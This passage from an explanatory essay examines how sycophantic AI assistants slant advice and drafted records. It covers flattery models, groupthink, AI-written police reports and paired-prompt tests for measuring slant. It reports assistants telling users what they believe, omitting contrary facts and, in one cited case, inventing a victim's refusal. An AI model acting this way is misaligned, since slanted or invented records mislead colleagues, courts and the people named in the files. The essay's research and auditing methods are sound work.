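People who expect an adviser to flatter them can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann set this out in a simple model. The assistant has an honest estimate *s* of the best answer and shifts it by an amount β toward the user's leaning. It sends the message

*m* = *s* + β*d*,

where *d* is +1 for a user who leans high and −1 for a user who leans low. The user expects a shift of *e* and subtracts it, then averages the corrected message with her own view. If *w* is the weight she gives the message, advice changes the gap between two users with opposite leanings by

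*w* × [2(β − *e*) − initial gap].

Suppose two housing officers are deciding what share of a repair bill a landlord should pay. One leans toward 70% and the other toward 30%, a gap of 40 points. The assistant's honest estimate is 50%, and both officers give its message the same weight as their own view (*w* = 0.5).

| Actual shift | Shift the officers expect | Messages | Final views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
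| 10 | 10 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 80 and 20 | 75 and 25 | 50 |

Flattery does no damage if the officers expect exactly as much of it as they get. Even if they expect none, a mild shift in the advice toward each officer's view only makes the advice less useful. The assistant drives the officers further apart only when the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the initial gap between them.

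People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which fits this explanation well if frequent users had learned to expect flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't measure how much flattery anyone expected. Other evidence, such as the number-rule experiment described earlier, suggests that people are poor at discounting flattery. Cheng and colleagues' labels didn't protect people either, though they identified text as written by an AI without warning that the AI flatters.

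### Whether a later reader can do the same

The model also gives reason to think that discounting will fail once advice becomes a record, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

A reader can correct for a slant only if she knows its direction. The inspector knows that she typed "another neglected leak", but a colleague who opens the file eight months later sees only what the assistant wrote. Suppose the file lists the landlord as 60% responsible for some damage, and assistants typically shift such figures by 10 points toward the author's view. The evidence might have supported 50%, if the author suspected the landlord, or 70%, if the author sympathised with him. If the colleague thinks these are equally likely, she should expect an average slant of zero, which gives her no reason to adjust the figure.

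All she can do is trust the file less. In the model, the right weight for a message is the variance of the reader's own view divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the message's error. If both are 100, the weight is 100/200, or a half. A 10-point slant in an unknown direction adds 10² = 100 to the error variance, bringing it to 200, so the best simple weighting gives the message 100/300, or a third. She would have to apply this discount to every file, including the accurate ones, and it still wouldn't remove the slant.

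A reader may have some clues about the author's leaning. In a small office, everyone may know which inspector distrusts which landlord. A harsh finding is itself a hint, because it is more likely to come from someone who was already suspicious. And if the reader knows that the whole department suspects landlords, she can give less weight to every finding of neglect. But these clues disappear as others reuse the record. The database field "cause: neglect" doesn't name its author, and a risk score may combine the work of dozens of people.

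Users who discount an assistant's agreement can also make good decisions and still leave slanted records. The inspector might read her assistant's draft, suspect that the assistant is just agreeing with her, and send for a plumber anyway. She could then sign the note unchanged because she is busy and nothing in it looks false. Her decision would be sound, but her colleague would be left with a slanted note. Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result could therefore hold for every user while the files get worse.

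### What groupthink is and how well the theory has held up

Most of an institution's important decisions involve more than one person. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis tried to explain why capable advisers had backed disastrous American foreign policies, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He blamed groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they fail to appraise the alternatives realistically.

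Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. The risk rose when a group cut itself off from outsiders, had a leader who promoted a favoured option, lacked a methodical way of weighing evidence, or drew its members from similar backgrounds. Stress raised the risk further, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. An AI assistant that leaves contrary evidence out of a briefing has much the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

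Later research supports parts of Janis's groupthink theory better than the whole. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted groupthink's symptoms, but cohesion and outside threats did not. A year later, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded in a review that the full model had little empirical support. Much of the early evidence came from famous failures, where researchers who already know the outcome can easily find symptoms. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms appear in many ordinary groups that don't meet Janis's conditions.

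These criticisms complicate the theory, but assistants remain a concern. If procedure matters more than cohesion, a committee whose members barely know each other could make the same kind of mistake when its only briefing reflects the chair's opinion.

### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. It said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that most of the estimate's major judgments, though not those about ballistic missiles, overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

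The agencies produced the estimate in under three weeks. To save time, they started from wording in existing papers, and as a result much of the estimate was a derived record. They didn't send the draft to outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outside review would have changed little, because "there was nobody out there with different views".

The committee blamed a "group think" presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. The presumption had some basis, since Iraq had lied about its programmes before 1991 and the agencies had underestimated them. But analysts read almost everything as confirmation. They tended to assume that equipment with both civilian and military uses was for weapons. They treated secretive purchasing as a sign of guilt, although Iraq also used front companies to import harmless goods. They assumed that informants who said there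 were no weapons were lying or ignorant, and they attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraqi concealment. The people gathering intelligence had instructions to find out where the weapons were, not whether they existed.

The committee also described an error it called "layering", in which analysts base a judgment mainly on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainties. The estimate stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have stockpiled 500 metric tons of chemical agents. This rested largely on a judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment rested largely on another, that a certain kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers of the estimate did not see how much its claims depended on the judgment about the truck.

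Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three steps in such a chain is 70% likely to be right if the step before it is. The whole chain then has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of being right. If each author drops the uncertainty of the earlier steps, the final reader will think the chance is 70%. Layering therefore makes a guess look like a fact, which is a different problem from double counting, where one report looks like several. The committee objected to the loss of doubts along the way, not to building on earlier judgments, which analysts often have to do. Doubts are lost in the same way when an inspector's suspicion becomes "cause: neglect".

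"Groupthink" describes only part of this failure, because some people did disagree. The Air Force argued in a footnote that Iraq's small drones probably had purposes other than delivering biological weapons. Agencies had argued since the spring of 2001 about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme. Yet the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the committee that he hadn't known about the dispute until the agencies drafted the estimate in September 2002. The CIA had also tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy's nuclear experts. An organisation can therefore look unanimous to its leaders while its specialists disagree, and a summary that leaves out the disagreement would make this more likely.

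The cause of the failure is disputed. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had led the agencies to exaggerate, and its members approved the findings unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), from Ron Wyden's office. But according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), the shift between earlier assessments and the estimate "suggests, but does not prove", undue influence on the agencies. Analysts who shared their leaders' presumption could have written much the same document as analysts who wanted to please them.

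The case involved no AI and gives only limited support to the fifth premise. Senators had asked for the estimate to inform their decisions about Iraq, so the record clearly mattered to them. But the committee did not try to determine whether a more careful estimate would have changed anyone's vote.

### Two committees

In a hypothetical case, two five-member committees are deciding whether the landlord in the housing example should lose his licence. Ten facts bear on the decision, five against him and five in his favour. On each committee, three members, including the chair, suspect him, and the other two have doubts. Every assistant is equally agreeable and gives its user four facts that support the user's view and one that doesn't.

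In the first committee, each member prepares with a private assistant. The three who suspect the landlord read mostly facts against him, and the two doubters read mostly facts in his favour. Together they know at least eight of the ten facts. In the second committee, everyone reads one briefing that an assistant drafted to suit the chair. All five members know the same five facts, and only one favours the landlord. The other four facts in his favour can't come up unless somebody has looked elsewhere.

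Suppose each document shifts its reader's opinion by an amount *b* toward the view it supports. In the first committee, three members move one way and two the other, so the average shift is (3*b* − 2*b*)/5, or *b*/5. In the second, all five move the same way, so the average shift is *b*. The second committee's average opinion therefore shifts five times as far, even though the assistants are equally sycophantic in both cases.

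The first committee did better because of the two doubters. If all five members had suspected the landlord, their private assistants would have shifted the average by *b*, just as the shared briefing did. The committee might even have done worse than with the shared briefing, because members who saw five different documents making the same case could easily count the same evidence more than once.

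Disagreement causes problems too. If the members respond as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, they will arrive more sure of themselves and perhaps less interested in other people's perspectives. They could vote three to two without having persuaded one another. They may also overlook things that only some of them know. Since the 1980s, experiments by Garold Stasser and others have found that groups spend too much of their discussion on information that everyone already has, so the landlord's best argument might get no attention even if it is in two members' notes.

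However, real assistants may be more helpful than this. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study raised enough opposing considerations to narrow disagreements, so private assistants could bring members closer together for good reasons. The thought experiment shows only that the first committee has more to consider, not that it will reach the better decision.

Members of the second committee could discount the briefing if they knew that it reflected the chair's opinion. But if it reads like a neutral summary, they face the same problem as the inspector's colleague. Those who recognise the slant may still keep quiet to please the chair. The briefing could be slanted even if the chair never stated an opinion, since So and Imas found some evidence that an assistant's advice can shift when it is told only whom it reports to.

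### When agreeable assistants produce groupthink

Experiments on AI in groups are starting to appear, although none seems to have compared these two committees directly. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the share of AI agents in groups working toward a shared description. People were more likely to adopt contributions that resembled their own or were close to the group's average. They were less willing to adopt a contribution if they thought it came from an AI, but this reluctance was weaker in groups with a high proportion of agents. The reluctance might protect a committee from an AI that openly takes part in its discussion, but it would do little about a briefing that the chair hands out under her own name.

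A committee could also ask an assistant to simulate a debate instead of holding one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models overstated agreement when they replayed a human discussion on a reasoning task. If the same happens with policy questions, a chair who tests a proposal on a simulated panel may expect less opposition than real colleagues would raise.

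Groups can also use AI to preserve disagreement, for example by having it argue for dissenting members. The effect depends on whose view the assistant supports and who reads the result. Agreeable assistants are most likely to narrow a group's thinking when everyone relies on one document, that document follows the view of someone powerful, and members haven't formed their own opinions or looked at the source material. The danger is greater if members don't know whose view shaped the document.

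In groupthink, as Janis described it, members give up alternatives because they want to agree. Members of the second committee might be willing to argue but not know there is anything to argue about, so their problem need not be groupthink in his sense. Encouraging them to speak up wouldn't help much, because they don't know the missing facts. The first committee could have the same problem if the chair, to save time, had her assistant merge the five members' papers into one before the meeting.

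## What a record's provenance can and cannot show

A later reader can correct for slant only if she knows which way the author leaned. She could learn this from the record's provenance, its documented history. But institutions mostly keep such histories to prove that a document is genuine, and slanted notes are usually genuine too.

### A genuine note can be unreliable

ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, names four qualities that a record should have. The inspector's note has three of them.

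| Quality | Meaning | The inspector's note |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The named person really made the record at the stated time | She signed it after the visit |
| Integrity | The record is complete and nobody has tampered with it | The text hasn't changed since |
| Usability | People can find, open and understand it | Her colleague finds it in seconds |
| Reliability | The content is a full and accurate account of the facts | It gives a cause that no one established |

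Signatures, timestamps and access controls protect authenticity and integrity. Software can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash still matched eight months later, that would be strong evidence that the note reads as it did when the inspector signed it, but no evidence of whether there was a leak.

To make records reliable, the standard also recommends that people with direct knowledge of an event record it at the time or soon afterwards. The inspector followed this advice, since she had been in the flat and signed the note herself, but the assistant that drafted the note had not been there.

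### Tracing the note

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a common vocabulary for provenance called PROV. It describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a photograph or a draft. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as drafting does. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. If someone makes one entity by changing or building on another, PROV links the two with the relation "was derived from".

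The housing example looks like this in PROV's terms:

| Entity | Activity | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and moisture readings | Visiting the flat | Inspector | No earlier record |
| Prompt ("another neglected leak") | Asking for a note | Inspector | No earlier record |
| First draft | Drafting | Assistant, acting for the inspector | Prompt |
| Signed note | Checking and signing | Inspector | First draft |
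| Database entry ("cause: neglect") | Copying the finding | Department's software | Signed note |
| Quarterly summary | Counting cases | Department's software | Database entry |
| Risk score | Scoring landlords | Department's software | Quarterly summary |

A colleague who doubts the risk score can use the last column to trace it back through the summary, the database entry, the note and the draft. All of them depend on a finding of neglect. Neglect is also the cause stated in the prompt, but nothing in the photographs or readings identifies a cause, so the finding must have come from the inspector's remark. The colleague can also see that the entry, the summary and the score all come from one note, which should keep her from counting them as separate evidence.

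Suppose the inspector had attached her photographs to the prompt. PROV distinguishes between an activity using an entity and a result being derived from it. The department's software could easily log that the assistant received the photographs, but it would be hard to determine whether any sentence in the draft depended on them. A history that lists six photographs beside the word "neglect" might therefore make the verdict look better supported than it is.

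### What to keep, and why the prompt matters most

To trace slant through a file, an institution needs six things:

- **Source material**, to establish whether the draft is slanted at all.
- **The prompt**, including any saved memories or retrieved files that the software added to it.
- **The model and its version**, along with its settings. Axon, a company that sells AI report-writing software to police, is building a way for the software to learn each agency's preferred style, so two agencies with the same model could get different drafts.
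- **The first draft**, to show what the assistant wrote before anyone changed it.
- **The edits**, to show what the reviewer caught or added.
- **Links to derived records**, to show where the finding went and what needs correcting if it is wrong.

Institutions often keep the source material for other reasons, but they are more likely to lose the prompt. The prompt is also harder to replace because it shows what the author believed before the draft existed. If someone asks the inspector in October what she thought in March, she will already have read and signed a document that blames the landlord.

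Suppose everything in an inspection record survives except the prompt, and the assistant's first draft blames a neglected leak. If the inspector typed "another neglected leak", the assistant deferred to her. If she asked for a neutral note, the assistant guessed, and it might make the same guess for every inspector. If she described a leak that the landlord had promised to fix, the draft might not be slanted. A reader can't tell from the draft which of these happened, and each calls for a different response.

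The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an example from a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. The input to an AI system included a statement that an assault victim was not taken to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The system wrote in its report that the victim had refused to go. Anyone with the input can see that the system invented the refusal, but someone with only the report might believe it or blame the officer for the error.

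A reader who knows what the author believed can also correct for a slant. In the earlier example, where a landlord was recorded as 60% responsible, a reader who learned from the prompt that the author suspected the landlord could subtract the 10 points the assistant usually adds toward the author's view.

A prompt contains what the inspector typed, which may not be everything she thought, and even a careful request can come from someone with a settled suspicion. The prompt also can't show that a draft is wrong, because the user's belief may be correct, so someone has to check the draft against the photographs.

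### Police reports without first drafts

American police departments have had to decide how much of this history to keep. A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how these reports influence charges, pretrial detention, plea bargains and sentencing.

Axon's Draft One writes a police report from a transcript of body-camera audio. By default it writes in the first person, as the officer. Officers can also narrate or type details that the audio missed, such as what they saw. Axon (2025) suggests including their "rationale for decisions". The officer then edits the draft and signs a statement that it matches her recollection.

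In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One kept neither its first draft nor the officer's edits. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, the draft was gone. If the final report said that someone "made a threatening gesture", nobody could check whether the officer or the software had written that.

An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't store Draft One's original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. The comparison is partly fair, since police departments never kept the sentences officers discarded. But officers wrote those sentences themselves, whereas Draft One's first draft is the best evidence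 of what the software contributed.

In response to criticism, Axon has also said that its safeguards make Draft One's use "visible at every stage". This is compatible with much of what EFF found. The logs recorded who requested a draft and who signed for it, but not which words came from the software.

### What the laws require

The Utah Legislature acted first with *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law, in force since May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. The record's author must also certify that they have checked it for accuracy. The law doesn't require agencies to keep drafts or logs.

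California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663, requires police reports written with AI to carry a label naming the AI program and an officer's signature verifying the facts. It also requires an audit trail. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. The bill as introduced would have required them to keep every draft.

California's law requires more than Utah's but covers fewer tools. Its definition of AI applies to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It would probably not cover an officer who typed a few remarks into a general chatbot, as the housing inspector did, but Utah's disclaimer rule would.

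Axon has since added a feature, announced for December 2025, that lets agencies keep original drafts to comply with new laws. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the feature, which is off by default. The table checks California's requirements, and Draft One with the feature on, against the six things needed to trace slant.

| Needed to trace slant | California's law | Draft One with retention on |
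|---|---|---|
| Source material | Audit trail must identify any footage used | Log identifies the recordings used |
| Prompt | Not required | Log shows that the officer added details, but not what they were |
| Model and version | Report must name the program, but not the version | Guide doesn't list the version among the logged details |
| First draft | Required | Kept |
| Edits | Not required | Not kept |
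| Links to derived records | Not required | Not described |

An auditor can compare the first draft with the signed report to see the overall effect of the edits, but can't recover the prompt this way. Axon's guide tells officers to treat their narration as "an informal memo for your eyes only", which the software will polish and work into the draft. An agency can also let officers generate a draft from narration alone, with no recording, in which case the draft would survive without the words it came from.

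Comparing a report with its AI-written first draft can mislead readers about where an opinion came from, which weakens a common argument for keeping first drafts. EFF welcomed California's rule because it would let judges and defence lawyers see which parts of a report the officer wrote. Suppose an officer narrates that a man "was obviously looking for a fight", and the software's draft describes him as "confrontational". A lawyer who compares the draft with the final report will attribute the word to the software, though the opinion was the officer's. If the body camera recorded nothing to support it, the lawyer can show that the claim is unsupported but not where it came from.

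The amount of editing is a poor guide too. Agencies can set Draft One to require changes to between 10% and 40% of the words, and moving words counts as a change. An officer could meet the requirement by rearranging sentences and leave "confrontational" unchanged.

Most other American rules were still proposals or local decisions in late 2026. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, notes that an office of New York's attorney general and a task force in Washington State had recommended disclosure. Wyoming required neither disclosure nor retention, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), although police in three of its cities were testing AI for reports or evidence. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, would not accept AI-assisted narratives at all.

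### How copying breaks the history

Draft One's users can paste its text into another company's records system, which leaves the report in a different system from Axon's log. Officers can also delete the text that labels a draft as AI-generated, and they can copy up to half of a draft in short passages before the software prompts them to sign anything.

Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that some police chiefs didn't know which reports came from Draft One, because officers were pasting its text into reports they presented as their own. He says this bypassed all the disclaimers and audit trails. Axon's guide suggests that a trace would remain, since the log records every draft request. But the log shows only that an officer requested a draft about a recording, not that a particular paragraph in another company's system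 came from that draft.

Labels help an institution find its AI-assisted records. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report and found more than 3,000 such reports by searching for "draft one". Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list of theirs. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty, Axon, the supplier, exported the data from its own tracking. A supplier can therefore hold part of a record's history that the institution lacks, and a department that changes suppliers could lose access to it.

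### What readers can tell from the text alone

Without a label, even experienced readers may not notice that a report came from an AI system. In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Adams et al. recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. These reviewers made 354 evaluations of 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying which ones.

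They did rate the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. This evidence is modest, because accuracy (*p* = 0.038) was one of several ratings the researchers tested, and overall quality didn't differ reliably. All six ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports. If the ratings were independent and equally likely to differ in either direction, all six would be lower by chance 1.6% of the time, and all six would differ in the same direction 3.1% of the time. But one reviewer's ratings of the same report are unlikely to be independent. The accuracy ratings are also reviewers' impressions, not counts of errors.

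The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that AI prose doesn't fool experienced police managers, but the approval rates seem less reassuring. The reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group, so whatever they noticed about accuracy did not make them less likely to approve the AI-assisted reports. Adams et al. also found that supervisors rated these reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript, yet approved them at the same rate.

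The study didn't test whether the drafts favoured the officer's view. It shows that an institution can't rely on its supervisors to work out a report's origins later, so somebody has to record them when the report is made.

### What a label leaves out

A label shows that an AI system helped write a document, but not whether the text is slanted or in which direction. Labels also become less informative as AI use becomes routine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants help write 900 of a department's 1,000 notes and slant 10% of them, while 5% of the other notes are slanted. A note picked at random then has a 9.5% chance of being slanted, and learning that it carries a label raises that chance only to 10%.

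A label also does not necessarily make readers more cautious. In the experiments on personal conflicts, labelling advice as AI-written did not reduce its influence.

The slant may also come from the software's vendor rather than the user. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that companies selling police both report-writing software and other technology have an interest in how reports portray their products. If a company acted on that interest, the label would still be accurate and the prompt would look innocent, so only comparing the report with its source material could expose the slant.

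### The cost of keeping prompts

A department that keeps prompts has more sensitive information to protect, because an inspector's prompts could include a tenant's illness, the name of a neighbour who complained, or a blunt opinion of a landlord. The department may also have to hand the prompts over in a dispute, the kind of disclosure Axon's product manager wanted to spare his customers. But the words "another neglected leak" in a prompt could be the most useful evidence in the file for a landlord contesting "cause: neglect".

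This problem is smaller for drafts in California, because under state law an AI-generated draft is not an officer's statement. The same protection would be harder to justify for a prompt, because the officer wrote it.

Staff who know that someone may read their prompts might word them more neutrally, or they might use AI outside the department's systems. The inspector might type "damp on bedroom wall, cause unclear", which would give the assistant less to agree with and probably produce a better note. Or she might type her real opinion into a chatbot on her own phone and paste the result into the file, in which case the department's log would show no AI involvement in the note. Both responses are plausible, but how common each would be is unknown.

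Some police officers already use free public AI tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In November 2026, Handlogten, a retired public safety lieutenant, looked for rules on unapproved AI tools in policing and found none above the level of individual agencies. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, updated that June, didn't mention generative AI. If an officer pastes an AI-written paragraph from her own phone into a report, the department will have no log of it, and the results from the 92 reviewers suggest that her supervisor is unlikely to notice.

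## How to test assistants and existing records for slant

A housing department that worries about slant needs to check both whether its assistant slants drafts and whether its files already contain slanted records, because one result doesn't establish the other. An assistant that passes a test this year may have replaced one that would have failed, and the old assistant's notes would still be on file. Slanted files don't prove that an assistant is at fault, since inspectors may have introduced the slant themselves.

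### Testing an assistant with paired prompts

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, point out that sycophancy is a claim about cause. To call a note sycophantic is to say that the same model, given the same facts, would have written something different for a user with a different opinion. A paired-prompt test checks this directly by having the assistant draft from the same source material under opposite stated beliefs:

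1. Choose source material from real cases, such as photographs and moisture readings. Include some cases with an obvious cause and many without one.
2. Write two opposite beliefs, such as "another neglected leak" and "another lifestyle problem". Match them in length and certainty.
3. Ask for a note on every case under each belief, in separate sessions, and change nothing else in the request.
4. Ask for a third note with no belief in the request.
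5. Remove giveaways such as "as you suspected", shuffle the notes, and pass them to scorers who don't know which request produced which note.
6. Compare the verdicts in each pair and the facts that each note leaves out.

The user beliefs stated in a test should add no evidence, because an assistant ought to respond to evidence. Ye and colleagues describe a definition under which a model is sycophantic only to the extent that it moves further toward the user's position than a perfectly rational reader of the same evidence would.

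Testers who try only one belief can mistake an assistant's own opinion for deference. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that a small Llama model agreed 90% of the time with a user who said books were better than movies. It disagreed about as often when the user said the opposite, which suggests a preference for books rather than deference. On seven other topics, such as cats and dogs, it agreed 93% of the time on average whichever side the user took. An assistant that blames neglect regardless of what the inspector believes isn't deferring to her, but it has a bias the department should know about.

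The obvious cases help check that a less agreeable assistant still accepts true statements. When Buchan altered the model's internal activity to make it less agreeable, its agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but it also agreed 14% less often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test made up entirely of mistaken beliefs would have missed the second drop.

Scorers shouldn't know where a text came from, because that can change how they judge it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when they didn't know the source, and much less when the researchers named one.

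### A worked example

Suppose the department tests its assistant on 200 cases and gets these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| | Other note also blames neglect | Other note doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Note for a user who suspects landlords blames neglect | 54 | 18 |
| Note for a user who suspects landlords doesn't | 4 | 124 |

The "other note" is the one for a user who suspects tenants. In 178 cases the two verdicts match. In 18 pairs they differ in the direction of the stated belief, and in 4 they differ in the opposite direction. The net slant is

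(18 − 4)/200 = 7 percentage points.

Put another way, the assistant blames neglect in 36% of its notes for the first user and 29% of its notes for the second.

The 4 pairs matter because assistants choose their words partly at random, so two notes on the same case can differ even if the belief has no effect. Random differences should fall either way equally often, like coin tosses. The chance that 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4, in either direction, is

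*p* = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315)/2²² ≈ 0.004.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the size of the slant is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5 points. A test on 50 cases might have produced a split of 5 to 1, which would have made the slant look slightly larger, at 8 points, but with a *p* of 0.22.

The neutral notes help locate the slant. If 30% of them give neglect as the cause, then suspecting landlords adds 6 points and suspecting tenants subtracts only 1, so this assistant defers mostly to people who blame landlords. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar baseline, comparing a model's judgement of a post by an unspecified person with its reply when the user wrote the post. A neutral request doesn't guarantee truth, however, because an assistant that habitually attributes problems to leaks will do so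 in its neutral notes too.

Bhalla and Gligorić measure the difference as the base-10 logarithm of one rate divided by the other. The invented assistant scores log(36/29), or about 0.09. On moral judgements of Reddit posts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52. This score is useful for comparing models, but a rise from 1% to 2% scores the same as a rise from 40% to 80%, even though the second rise would add 40 times as many extra findings of neglect to the records. A department should probably measure the difference in percentage points.

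Two notes can also reach the same verdict and still be slanted by what they leave out. To measure this, Cho and colleagues had models list the facts in each court decision, label each fact as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and check whether the summary included it. Their score is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones. If five facts point to neglect and five point elsewhere, a note that includes four of the first group and one of the second scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the note written for someone with the opposite belief scores −0.4, the gap is 1.0, which is wide, even though both notes may end with "cause unknown". Scorers should rate tone separately, since Balani and Panda found that it often shifts while the facts stay the same.

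### What the test can miss

The basic test changes only what the user types. An assistant may also infer the user's beliefs from saved memory, a job title or earlier conversations, so a tester who starts with a blank account could pass an assistant that slants notes for real staff. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stored profiles placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different user.

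Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how to test the effect of personal information in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models the same questions with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved past conversations, and with both. Personal information worsened their measure of sycophancy by 61.7% on average. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout and that user context did not increase it in GPT-5.1. Because models can differ, the department has to test the product its staff use, with their settings. To test job titles, it could leave out the belief and describe the user only as a housing inspector in one request and as a landlord's agent in the other.

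How users word their beliefs can also decide the result. In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiments, models generally deferred more to confident users, and most to users who phrased the belief as an instruction. When Llama 4 Scout had to pick the better of two answers, its score rose from 0.28 for tentative instructions to 1.83 for confident ones, but the score stayed near zero when the user phrased the belief as a question. Testers should copy the phrasing of real requests rather than invent polite ones.

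A test with a single request also can't reveal slant that builds up over a conversation. In one format of *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of verdicts that matched the simulated user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% as the conversation went on. Some of that increase may have been a reasonable response to good arguments, but an inspector who asks for three rewrites puts pressure on the assistant that a single-request test leaves out.

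### Redrafting a sample of old records

To check existing files for slant, the department can draw a random sample of notes and have someone write a new version of each from the source material, without seeing the old note or its prompt. An auditor then compares the two versions. Random sampling matters because disputed cases would mostly show what landlords with lawyers complain about.

A difference between the versions justifies questions but doesn't prove slant, since the inspector may have heard dripping behind the wall, which no photograph records. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, especially if an assistant does the redrafting, because it might make the same guess as the assistant that wrote the original. If the department has kept the prompts, the auditor can read them after the comparison and see whether the differences lean toward each author's view. Without the prompts, the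 auditor can detect only a slant that many notes share, because opposite slants from different inspectors will look like random error.

If a share *q* of the records is slanted, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 2% and *n* at 149,

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95.

If 2% of the records are slanted, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one slanted record. For the same chance, the department would need 299 records if the share were 1%, and 59 if it were 5%.

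This assumes that the auditor recognises every slanted record in the sample. An auditor who recognises one in three would need 448 records for the same chance of finding one if 2% are slanted. Finding one slanted record gives little information about how common they are. If the auditor finds three in 149, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.8%.

Showing that the changes lean in one direction takes even more records. Suppose 12 of the 149 verdicts change on redrafting. In 9 of those, the old note blamed neglect and the new one doesn't, and in the other 3 the reverse happened. By the coin-toss calculation, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

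### First drafts, complaints and warning signs

A department that keeps the assistant's first drafts can compare them with the signed notes to see which way its staff edit. If inspectors changed "unknown" to "neglect" 25 times and "neglect" to "unknown" 5 times, much of the slant is coming from the inspectors. But this comparison can't find slant that the assistant introduced and the inspector left alone, because the two versions will be identical.

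Complaints from users are a weaker guide. In the study by Dai and colleagues, most doctors left no comments, and one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. One category of complaints, about sleep medicine, seems to come largely from a single specialist, so it may reflect that doctor's persistence more than any particular weakness in the product.

Some warning signs appear in the records as a whole. Words such as "possible" and "cause unknown" may become rarer after an assistant is introduced, or minutes may no longer mention anyone who disagreed. If the department assigns flats at random, two inspectors should see about the same mix of causes, so a growing gap between their findings is another warning sign. If one found neglect in 35% of cases and the other in 25% before the assistant was introduced, and the figures are now 45% and 20%, the assistant may be amplifying what each already believed.

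None of these signs is proof. New moisture meters could reduce the number of unknown causes, and a form that requires a single cause would remove hedges even without AI. Introducing the assistant at different times in different offices would make it easier to separate its effects from these other causes.

### When the source material is gone

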